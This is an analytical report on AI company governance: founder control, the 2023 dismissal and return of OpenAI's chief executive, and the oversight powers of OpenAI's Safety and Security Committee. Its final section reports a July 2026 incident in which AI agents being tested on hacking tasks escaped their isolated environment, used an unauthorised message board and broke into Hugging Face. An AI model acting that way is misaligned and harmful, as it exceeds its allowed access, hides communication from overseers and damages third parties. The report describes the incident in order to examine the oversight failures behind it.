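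A board can be patient with a founder without being dominated by them. Fisman, Khurana and colleagues (2014), in *Governance and CEO Turnover*, distinguish protecting a CEO from the board from protecting the board from shareholders. Shareholders may blame a CEO for bad luck, and directors who fear them may dismiss a good one. Among large American companies between 1994 and 2007, boards with stronger takeover defences seem to have made better dismissal decisions, especially where more directors were independent or the CEO was fairly new. Such a board could give a founder time after a bad year, as Goshen and Hamdani want, and still dismiss one who was failing. Multi-class stock held by a founder, by contrast, protects the founder from the board as well as from shareholders.

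### Who pays when the harm falls outside the company?

Governance researchers usually study whether managers are serving themselves at shareholders' expense, as *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) points out. They less often study externalities, the costs a company imposes on people outside it.

Suppose an AI developer worth $500 billion can release a model that will add $20 billion to its value, with a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $10 trillion of damage. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so the risk of an accident costs them $5 billion on average, and the release still leaves them $15 billion better off. The same risk costs everyone else $95 billion on average. An independent and diligent board that cared only about shareholders would approve the release, just as a deferential one would. If no accident happens, which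 is 99 percent likely, the decision will look like a success in any study of returns.

Good returns at founder-led AI companies therefore don't show that their boards' deference was harmless, and might even come partly from risks that the companies passed on to others. Fahlenbrach found that founders spend more on research, which benefits shareholders if the research pays off, but people outside the company also need to know what it might do to them. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the filing for its stock-market listing. Shareholders can weigh such a risk against the expected profit, but most of the people exposed to it have no share in that profit.

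Boards controlled by investors would not necessarily protect outsiders better. *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) warns that founders may expose a company to excessive risk for the sake of a personal vision, but adds that hedge funds have strong incentives to gamble because they earn a share of their investors' gains. Wasserman found that venture investors can also increase the pressure at startups to "swing for the fences", according to strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*. Shifting power from a founder to such investors could make a dangerous release more likely.

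A founder who cares about more than money might do better. With enough votes, such a founder could hold back a profitable model without fear of dismissal, while a hired CEO under an investor-controlled board might not dare to. Goshen and Hamdani's theory doesn't cover this case, because the vision they defend is a plan for higher returns that all shareholders will share. The case for this founder needs a separate argument that the founder will use control to give up some of those returns.

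Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stock. Through a single share, they will still have 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters, though a separate trust elects most of the directors. Bebchuk and Kastiel would consider so much voting power with so little ownership a warning sign for shareholders. The low ownership could reassure outsiders, since founders who keep less of the profit have less to gain from a risky release. But money may not be the main temptation. A founder who thinks rival developers are more reckless could sincerely conclude that staying ahead of them is safest, and might then take the same risks as someone who only wanted to get rich.

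Directors who share the mission may find that reasoning especially hard to challenge. A deferential board will support the founder's decision to hold a model back or release it, so outsiders would rely almost entirely on one person's judgement. That judgement could get worse over the years, as Bebchuk and Kastiel fear it will in business matters.

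## Why did OpenAI's board fail to make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive, on November 17, 2023, and agreed to take him back four days later. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and nobody could overrule them. But to make the decision last, they needed employees who would stay, a successor who wanted the job, and continued support from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. They secured none of these before they acted, partly because they feared Altman would find out.

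Most of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Several of the people involved gave depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) in 2025, and the case reached a jury in spring 2026.

### Who was on the board?

In 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial business, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. A nonprofit has no owners, so no shareholders could vote the directors out. Microsoft had agreed to invest another $10 billion that year but had no seat on the board. Altman had one of the board's six votes and no special shares, so he lacked the protection that multi-class stock gives Mark Zuckerberg at Meta.

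Three of the six directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, were co-founders who worked at the company. Brockman was its president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three had jobs elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur.

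Four of the six directors, including Altman, owned no shares in OpenAI. The company regarded directors as independent if they had no financial interest in it, according to Toner's deposition, quoted in Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. By that definition even the chief executive could be an independent director, which no stock exchange would accept. But the rule meant that D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley had no OpenAI stock to lose by opposing Altman.

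The board had started 2023 with nine members. Three left that year: Reid Hoffman, an investor who had co-founded a rival AI company; Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. Their departures made a majority for removing Altman possible. Sutskever said in his deposition on October 1, 2025, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The table shows the arithmetic, assuming that a simple majority of sitting directors was enough.

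| Board | Directors | Votes needed | Position of the four who dismissed Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 9 | 5 | One vote short |
| November 16, 2023 | 6 | 4 | Exactly enough |
| If Toner had already left | 5 | 3 | Three remaining, so exactly enough |
| After they removed Altman and Brockman | 4 | 3 | Could lose one and keep a majority |

Altman and the three outside directors had disagreed for much of the year about who should fill the empty board seats. Toner testified that Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert and mostly proposed people from commercial startups, which contributed to a deadlock. In April 2023, Altman suggested that D'Angelo leave the board because Quora sold a product that used language models from OpenAI's competitors. The directors had already agreed that only close involvement with a company training its own competing models would disqualify someone.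 Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had begun supervising them more actively.

Toner said Altman also considered giving several hundred thousand dollars to Hurd's election campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. Altman dropped the idea after the three outside directors objected.

We rely mainly on Toner's interpretation of these disputes, and a chief executive can have good reasons for wanting directors with business experience. Still, the disputes look a lot like the bargaining over vacancies in Hermalin and Weisbach's model. The difference is that OpenAI's outside directors refused to give way even after ChatGPT had made Altman famous, and the seats stayed empty.

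In October 2023 the argument turned to whether Toner should keep her own seat. She had co-written a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety measures, and Altman told her it concerned him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*. Sutskever remembered the paper as praising the rival developer Anthropic, and he thought publishing it was close to inappropriate for a director. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board.

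The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argues that Helen Toner's departure would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing allies. With five directors left, Altman and Brockman would have needed one more vote, and they may well have expected Sutskever's. No testimony establishes that Altman planned this, but the outside directors could see the possibility, which gave them a reason to hurry.

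### What did the directors have against Altman?

Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He compiled a 52-page memo after the outside directors asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email. Sutskever said in his deposition that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

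Much of the memo was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever hadn't spoken to several of the other people he named, and said it hadn't occurred to him. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain employees, but didn't know whether they had. By 2025 he thought second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation.

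One of the more serious charges concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a model that OpenAI released in November 2023. Altman had allegedly said that OpenAI's lawyers had decided the model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review risky models before release. Sutskever admitted that he didn't know whether the board had reviewed it. But Murati had dealt with Altman on the matter herself, and she testified that his statement about the lawyers was false (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). On this charge, at least, her testimony is better evidence than the memo.

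McCauley confirmed that six incidents had contributed to the dismissal. Three concerned safety reviews: the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier claim that reviewers had approved three additions to GPT-4, and a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without the joint review and without Altman telling the directors. Altman had also launched ChatGPT without informing the board, delayed the appointment of a safety expert, and allegedly misquoted McCauley as saying that Toner should obviously leave.

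Toner testified that no single incident was decisive. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and candour and "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a longer version that includes "his manipulation of board processes". Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial, report that she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board supervise him. The directors learned that Altman owned OpenAI's startup investment fund only after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner and emailed the company.

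These complaints have little to do with Altman's skill at building products. Poor information can lead a board to stop investigating, as in Hermalin's model, but OpenAI's directors treated it as a reason to dismiss Altman. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". If those doubts were justified, good results could hardly make up for the problem, because the directors would still have had no reliable way to know what risks he was taking.

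Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute, and Sutskever and Murati now run competitors of OpenAI. Musk's lawyers, who wanted the court to remove Altman, presented much of this testimony. However, Sutskever and Murati also gave evidence that made the board look bad. Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and they would have lost value if his testimony had damaged the company. That makes the broad complaint about candour fairly credible, even if some of the details are wrong.

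### Why did the explanation persuade so few people?

On November 16, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document dismissing Altman and naming Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit as president.

The directors announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Field calls the announcement strikingly vague in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, and recalls how quickly conspiracy theories spread without an explanation. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had failed to disclose.

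The directors had lowered their opinion of Altman because of evidence that hardly anyone else had seen. Employees and investors still judged him by ChatGPT's success, so to them the board seemed to be dismissing an excellent chief executive for no reason. A short statement could not change their minds, however strong the evidence behind it.

The directors may have had reasons to say so little. Publishing the screenshots would have exposed Murati as their source, and Altman might have sued over detailed accusations. Sutskever later said the board had received poor legal advice, but WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* doesn't specify what the advice was. The directors also misjudged how people would react. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way.

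The problem resembles the pluralistic ignorance that Westphal and Bednar found on boards, but it arose among the executives. Several had complained about Altman privately, and the directors seem to have taken this as a sign that senior staff would support them. But complaining to a director in confidence doesn't commit an executive to repeating the complaint in front of 800 colleagues.

### Why was there no successor?

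Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. In September 2022 she had written down her complaints about his management and apparently shared them with him. But she testified that she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and that she had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully because OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

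Toner remembered Murati's role differently. She said Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the directors could make the dismissal seem legitimate, and didn't understand that her own support would have done that. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." The two accounts would be compatible if Murati wanted the board to make Altman behave better but not to dismiss him, and the directors mistakenly thought she wanted him dismissed.

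By Sunday, November 19, Murati was texting Altman about how to get him reinstated, and they exchanged 78 messages in 14 hours. That night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy". Shear was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

The directors had no successor who both knew the company and wanted the job. In *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), Patricia Lenkov, who recruits executives and directors, said OpenAI needed not just a Plan B but a Plan C in case it lost Altman. But a succession plan might not have been enough. When Altman returned, he wrote to employees that his leadership team was "clearly ready to run the company without me". If that was true, OpenAI already had people who could do the job, but they wanted him to have it.

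In Hermalin's terms, Altman's advantage over a successor may have been small based on ability alone, but very large once his most likely successors sided with him.

### Why did almost all the employees sign?

OpenAI had about 800 employees, according to Good Morning America, and more than 750 of them signed a letter to the board threatening to leave for Microsoft. They wanted the directors to resign and Altman to return. They also complained that the directors had replaced Murati, the first to sign, as interim chief executive.

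Many employees had a lot of money at stake. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. While Microsoft was preparing to hire everyone, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The $25 billion averages about $31 million per person across 800 people, though senior staff certainly held far more than most.

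Even an employee who agreed with the directors had reasons to sign the letter. If Altman returned, her shares would probably be worth more, and she wouldn't be one of the fifty or so people who had refused to support him. If he didn't, she could take a job at Microsoft. Signing also became safer, and refusing more awkward, as more of her colleagues signed. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees wanted the crisis to end with the company intact, but weaker evidence that they trusted Altman. It can't show whether the charges were true, because few employees knew what the charges were.

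Money can't fully explain the employees' support for Altman, since some presumably thought that he was a good leader and that the directors had treated him badly. The signatories objected to how the board had dismissed him, and WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the dismissal, largely agreed.

OpenAI's employees had no board seats and, under the nonprofit structure, could not elect directors, but they could leave together. Altman's position depended much more on this than on any legal right. His situation was the reverse of Murati's later one at Thinking Machines, because he had no protection against the board but his staff were prepared to follow him out.

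### How did Microsoft influence the result without a vote?

On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group, and it offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. This made the employees' threat to quit much more credible. 750 people could hardly have found new employers separately in a week, but at Microsoft they could keep the same colleagues, boss and probably research.

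Microsoft was also unusually well placed to continue without OpenAI. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes, the companies' 2023 agreement gave Microsoft rights to all of OpenAI's intellectual property except artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI uses that term for AI that surpasses people at most valuable work. If Microsoft had also hired OpenAI's staff, it would have had most of what made OpenAI valuable.

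Nadella and his colleagues at Microsoft also discussed 14 people who might join the board if Altman returned. They vetoed at least two, and one of the 14 later became a director. Formally these were only suggestions, as Nadella called them. Still, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, was helping to choose directors within days of the dismissal, although OpenAI had deliberately denied its investors a say in who sat on the board.

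Nadella wanted Altman back because Microsoft had committed billions of dollars to a company in danger of collapse, and any large investor would have tried to protect that money. OpenAI's structure prevented Microsoft from voting for directors, but OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's money and computing power.

### Why did the directors give in?

On Monday, Sutskever changed sides. He signed the employees' letter and said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). He testified that he did so because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and he called the reversal a "Hail Mary" (Observer, *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case*). He had about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, but said he hadn't been worried about losing them.

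D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley still had three of the four votes. Nobody could remove them, and the letter had no legal force. In the early hours of Monday, Murati had told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply didn't want him in charge of AGI.

At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A director of an ordinary company could hardly have taken that position, but a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but he didn't think these were among them.

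Toner's reasoning was sound in principle, because a nonprofit set up to make AI benefit humanity might serve that purpose better by closing than by acting recklessly. Microsoft's offer weakened it in practice. If the employees moved, Altman would lead nearly the same team at a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission, and the nonprofit would legally control a business with almost no staff. The directors could have kept Altman out of OpenAI by holding out, but he could still have developed the technology they worried about at Microsoft.

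To keep OpenAI going, the directors also spoke to the leaders of Anthropic over the weekend about merging the companies and having Anthropic take over the leadership. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and Sutskever remembered two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, joining the call. He was very unhappy with the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive". He said Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. He didn't know which side had proposed them. A merger might have provided both a chief executive and a research team, but the directors sought these only after dismissing Altman.

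The settlement on November 21 gave each side something. Altman returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Neither Altman nor Brockman got his board seat back at first, and the new directors promised an independent review. Microsoft got a non-voting observer on the board, according to messages that Altman and Taylor sent to employees.

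Blue Bell's directors also gave way to a chief executive they had voted to restrain, but Paul Kruse threatened only his own resignation, whereas nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave. Most of the OpenAI directors who had opposed Altman lost their seats. We don't know how many employees would really have left, and the directors would have had to risk the whole company to find out. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI hadn't lost a single employee, so the threat went untested. Some employees might have stayed once they had seen the evidence, and Microsoft might have hesitated to pay $25 billion for their shares.

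### Could a better process have worked?

Sutskever thought the board had rushed because it was inexperienced. Nadella called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". On this view, the directors had a reasonable case but lost the trust of people whose help they needed because they failed to interview witnesses, hear Altman's response, prepare a successor or explain their decision.

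Another view is that the board already lacked the practical power to remove Altman, and better preparation would not have changed that. Even after a six-month inquiry, employees would still have had shares to sell, and Microsoft would still have had an investment to protect. Altman had also recruited or promoted many of the senior staff, as founders usually do.

Preparing more would also have been risky, because the directors had exactly the four votes they needed and would have failed if one had changed their mind. If they had interviewed a dozen executives, Altman would almost certainly have heard about it and could have tried to win over Sutskever or replace a director. Secrecy helped them reach a vote, but it also left them without allies afterward. Many boards planning to dismiss a popular founder probably face a similar problem.

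However, the directors didn't have to do everything in secret. Once they had four votes, they could have removed Altman and Brockman from the board, put Altman on leave, and hired a law firm to investigate before deciding whether to dismiss him. Employees might still have revolted, but they would have been demanding an end to an inquiry rather than the return of a chief executive who had apparently done nothing wrong.

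Murati's behaviour is the best evidence that the board's process mattered. She knew more about the complaints than almost anyone outside the board, and she asked for a better justification before choosing a side. If the directors had won her public support beforehand, the staff might have split. Even then, the dismissal might not have lasted, given how much money depended on Altman's return.

According to Quartz (2026), Altman testified that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and that the directors told him little beyond their claim that he hadn't been candid. He said he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings, as ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports. If he is right, the employees and Microsoft corrected a serious mistake by four inexperienced directors whom nobody could vote out.

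Taylor testified at the trial that Altman had been "forthright with me and the other board members". But Taylor joined after the dismissal, and Altman had good reason to be more careful with the new board after losing his job over a lack of candour. Taylor's testimony therefore doesn't show how Altman treated the previous board. Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all said under oath that he sometimes gave colleagues or directors misleading information. Their accounts don't establish whether he meant to mislead anyone, or whether dismissing him was the right response.

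### What did the review and the court decide?

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023. It reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, but OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had hurried, given important people no warning, and acted without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that they hadn't expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

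This was a weaker exoneration than it may sound. A board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without showing that it had to, and very little conduct would require dismissal. WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and reasons, one of which was that Altman hadn't been consistently candid. The law firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, roughly as Toner did.

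WilmerHale's finding that the decision didn't arise from concerns about product safety is harder to reconcile with the testimony, since three of McCauley's six incidents involved safety reviews. The directors may have worried more that Altman had misinformed them about how OpenAI checked a particular model than that the model was dangerous. Soon after leaving the board, Toner wrote that the directors hadn't acted out of a desire to slow down OpenAI's work, according to Fortune (2023). Without the full report, outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale weighed the individual incidents.

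Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, oversaw the review. McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor's impartiality because Altman had earlier proposed him for the board and Taylor had mentioned their long acquaintance, but Sutskever knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence. Even if WilmerHale did its work well, there is reason for some caution about the result, because a finding that Altman had to go would have reopened the crisis that Taylor and Summers had joined the board to end.

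Jurors at the 2026 trial heard a harsher assessment from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. He said a nonprofit's board couldn't accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and falsely claiming it didn't need one, even if the model turned out to be safe. But his opinion depended on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume.

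The court never ruled on whether Altman had misled his directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed Musk's claims.

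## Is OpenAI's rebuilt board more independent?

Formally, OpenAI's directors are more independent of management than the ones who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Altman is now the only director who works at the company. Two state attorneys general have set conditions for OpenAI's governance, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to control, and OpenAI discloses little about what they do there.

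### Who joined the board after the dismissal?

The settlement in November 2023 left Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo in charge of the board, which gave them a large say in choosing later directors. Altman was a director again by May 2024, when OpenAI named him to a new Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer (OpenAI, 2024). The committee advised the full board on safety decisions, so Altman, the chief executive, was helping to supervise his own work. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee that June.

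In September 2024 Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. According to The Decoder, OpenAI described the committee as an independent oversight body that could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. By mid-2026 Kolter, Sue Desmond-Hellmann and Adebayo Ogunlesi had joined the board and Summers had left, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

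Two bankers joined OpenAI's board in July 2026. David Vélez founded and runs the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince is chairman and chief executive of the American bank BNY. Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses. In *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, Dina (2026) sees the appointments as preparation for a stock-market listing, perhaps as soon as 2027. In September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's.

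If nobody has left since, the two boards look like this:

| Directors | Vote on the nonprofit's board | Vote on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Yes | Yes |
| D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Taylor, Vélez, Vince | Yes | Yes |
| Christiano, Kolter | Yes | No, observers only |
| Total votes | 11 | 9 |

D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss Altman, is the only outside director left from before November 2023. The other nine joined after the dismissal, so 90 percent of the outside directors are co-opted by a version of Coles and colleagues' measure that starts from Altman's return. That figure overstates Altman's influence, because Taylor arrived through a settlement that Altman's opponents also accepted, and Altman has only one vote on new directors. Still, he was on the board when it added at least Nakasone, Vélez, Vince and Christiano, and all four joined knowing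 what had happened to the last directors who tried to remove him.

### What did the attorneys general require?

OpenAI first proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, pressed for changes, and the version OpenAI completed in October 2025 kept the nonprofit in control. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

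The Foundation holds a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it the sole power to appoint the Group's directors, regardless of the size of its stake. No founder can therefore gain control of the board by owning shares. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) uses the word "sole" only for the power to appoint them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, describes the power to remove directors as non-exclusive. If other shareholders also have that power, they might be able to remove directors who block a profitable release.

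The California agreement requires a majority of the Group's board to be independent, and only independent directors may sit on its committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. An independent director can't be an employee or manager, or have any relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the Group's board decides which relationships disqualify a director, much as boards do under stock exchange rules.

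These rules could matter more if OpenAI lists its shares. The Foundation alone elects the Group's directors, so OpenAI would probably qualify as a controlled company and could opt out of most of the stock exchange's independence requirements. The agreement with California would still apply.

The attorneys general also wanted less overlap between the boards. Kolter, as chair of the SSC, may not be a director of the Group, although he can attend its board meetings and see the same information as its directors. Within a year, a second person had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls for at least two such directors including Kolter, and Christiano's appointment met that condition several weeks before the deadline. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current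 NFP director" besides Kolter, where NFP means the nonprofit. If "current" means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the Group's board. By adding Christiano instead, it kept all the other directors on both boards.

Perhaps the most important condition covers safety and security issues. A PBC's directors usually balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's purpose, but on these issues OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI hasn't explained publicly which decisions count as safety and security issues, and nearly every release could also be described as a commercial decision.

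The attorneys general can enforce these promises, which partly makes up for the weakness of the PBC form. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means everyone. California's attorney general can take disputes to court in San Francisco, is entitled to meet senior Group staff every quarter, and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense when OpenAI wants to make certain fundamental changes.

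Some of the protections still depend on the directors, though. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N stock, and the attorneys general are entitled to notice but can't veto the decision. The SSC's authority comes from a September 2024 board resolution. A majority of the board could presumably narrow that authority after notifying California, but the attorneys general might then go to court. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on such a change are also directors of the Group.

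The Foundation has a large financial interest in OpenAI's success. Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 5 percent would cost it about $10 billion on paper. It will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Directors who serve on both boards have to ignore this financial interest when they decide safety questions, though they consider it in most of their other work. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks the agreements are stronger than earlier proposals, but she told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that for these directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI says that sharing directors avoids fragmented governance. The agreement also requires annual training on the directors' separate duties to each board,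 which the Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

### Who can stop a model's release?

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that might help criminals break into computer systems. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy it adopted in April 2025 for severe risks, staff first run automated tests and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The panel decides whether the model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of capability, and can ask for deeper testing if it isn't sure.

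If the model is rated High, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before release, and if it is rated Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development. Staff write a second report on how well the safeguards work, and the panel recommends releasing the model, testing it further or adding protections. But OpenAI's leadership has the final say within management, which Stokel-Walker reports means Altman or someone he designates.

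The SSC can overrule that decision and require changes or halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power could matter if a competitor had released a similar model with weaker protections. The framework then lets OpenAI lower its own safeguards under certain conditions, but the SSC could still refuse.

The strength of this check depends partly on what happens if the committee does nothing. The California agreement calls for a contract that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract. If every release needs the committee's approval, OpenAI can't release a model while directors are still asking questions, but if the committee only has a right to object, OpenAI can release the model unless the committee objects.

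Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 suggests that the committee does review models before release. He said it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His account is some evidence against the view of Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen. In October 2025 Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). But the length of the delays and the reasons for them aren't public, and a week's wait for more data would show much less independence than blocking a major product.

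The committee gets most of its information from the people it oversees. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee would receive regular technical reports and had reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model. Its members are all part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group. The Foundation could change this fairly easily, because the Group must supply the people and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable.

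Taylor, who chairs both boards, may not see much need for such staff. He testified that the Group "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the Foundation a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the Foundation's oversight role.

Changes to the company's safety staff matter to the committee for the same reason. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

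### What did the committee do about the July 2026 break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, so the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases couldn't have prevented the break-in. But the committee also oversees model development and can require safeguards during it.

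To intervene, the SSC would have needed to know there was a problem. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an unauthorised message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered, and the company soon restarted its cybersecurity tests. Any board can end up uninformed when information is gradually lost on the way to it. This case is similar, except that the warning seems to have been lost well below the directors. Not For Private Gain says it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier failures.

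The SSC's role after the break-in is slightly clearer. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' involvement on July 21, it said that the committee was overseeing the review and that staff were regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. A week later, OpenAI said it would also go over the completed review with the committee. These statements show that the committee was involved, but not whether it demanded anything that management wouldn't have done anyway.

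OpenAI didn't mention the SSC in its much longer account in August. The company described expensive decisions, including pausing some training of the models it planned to release and putting its largest planned training run on hold. The committee may have required these steps, approved them or only heard about them. Two days later OpenAI restarted the large run, and the committee's part in that decision isn't documented either.

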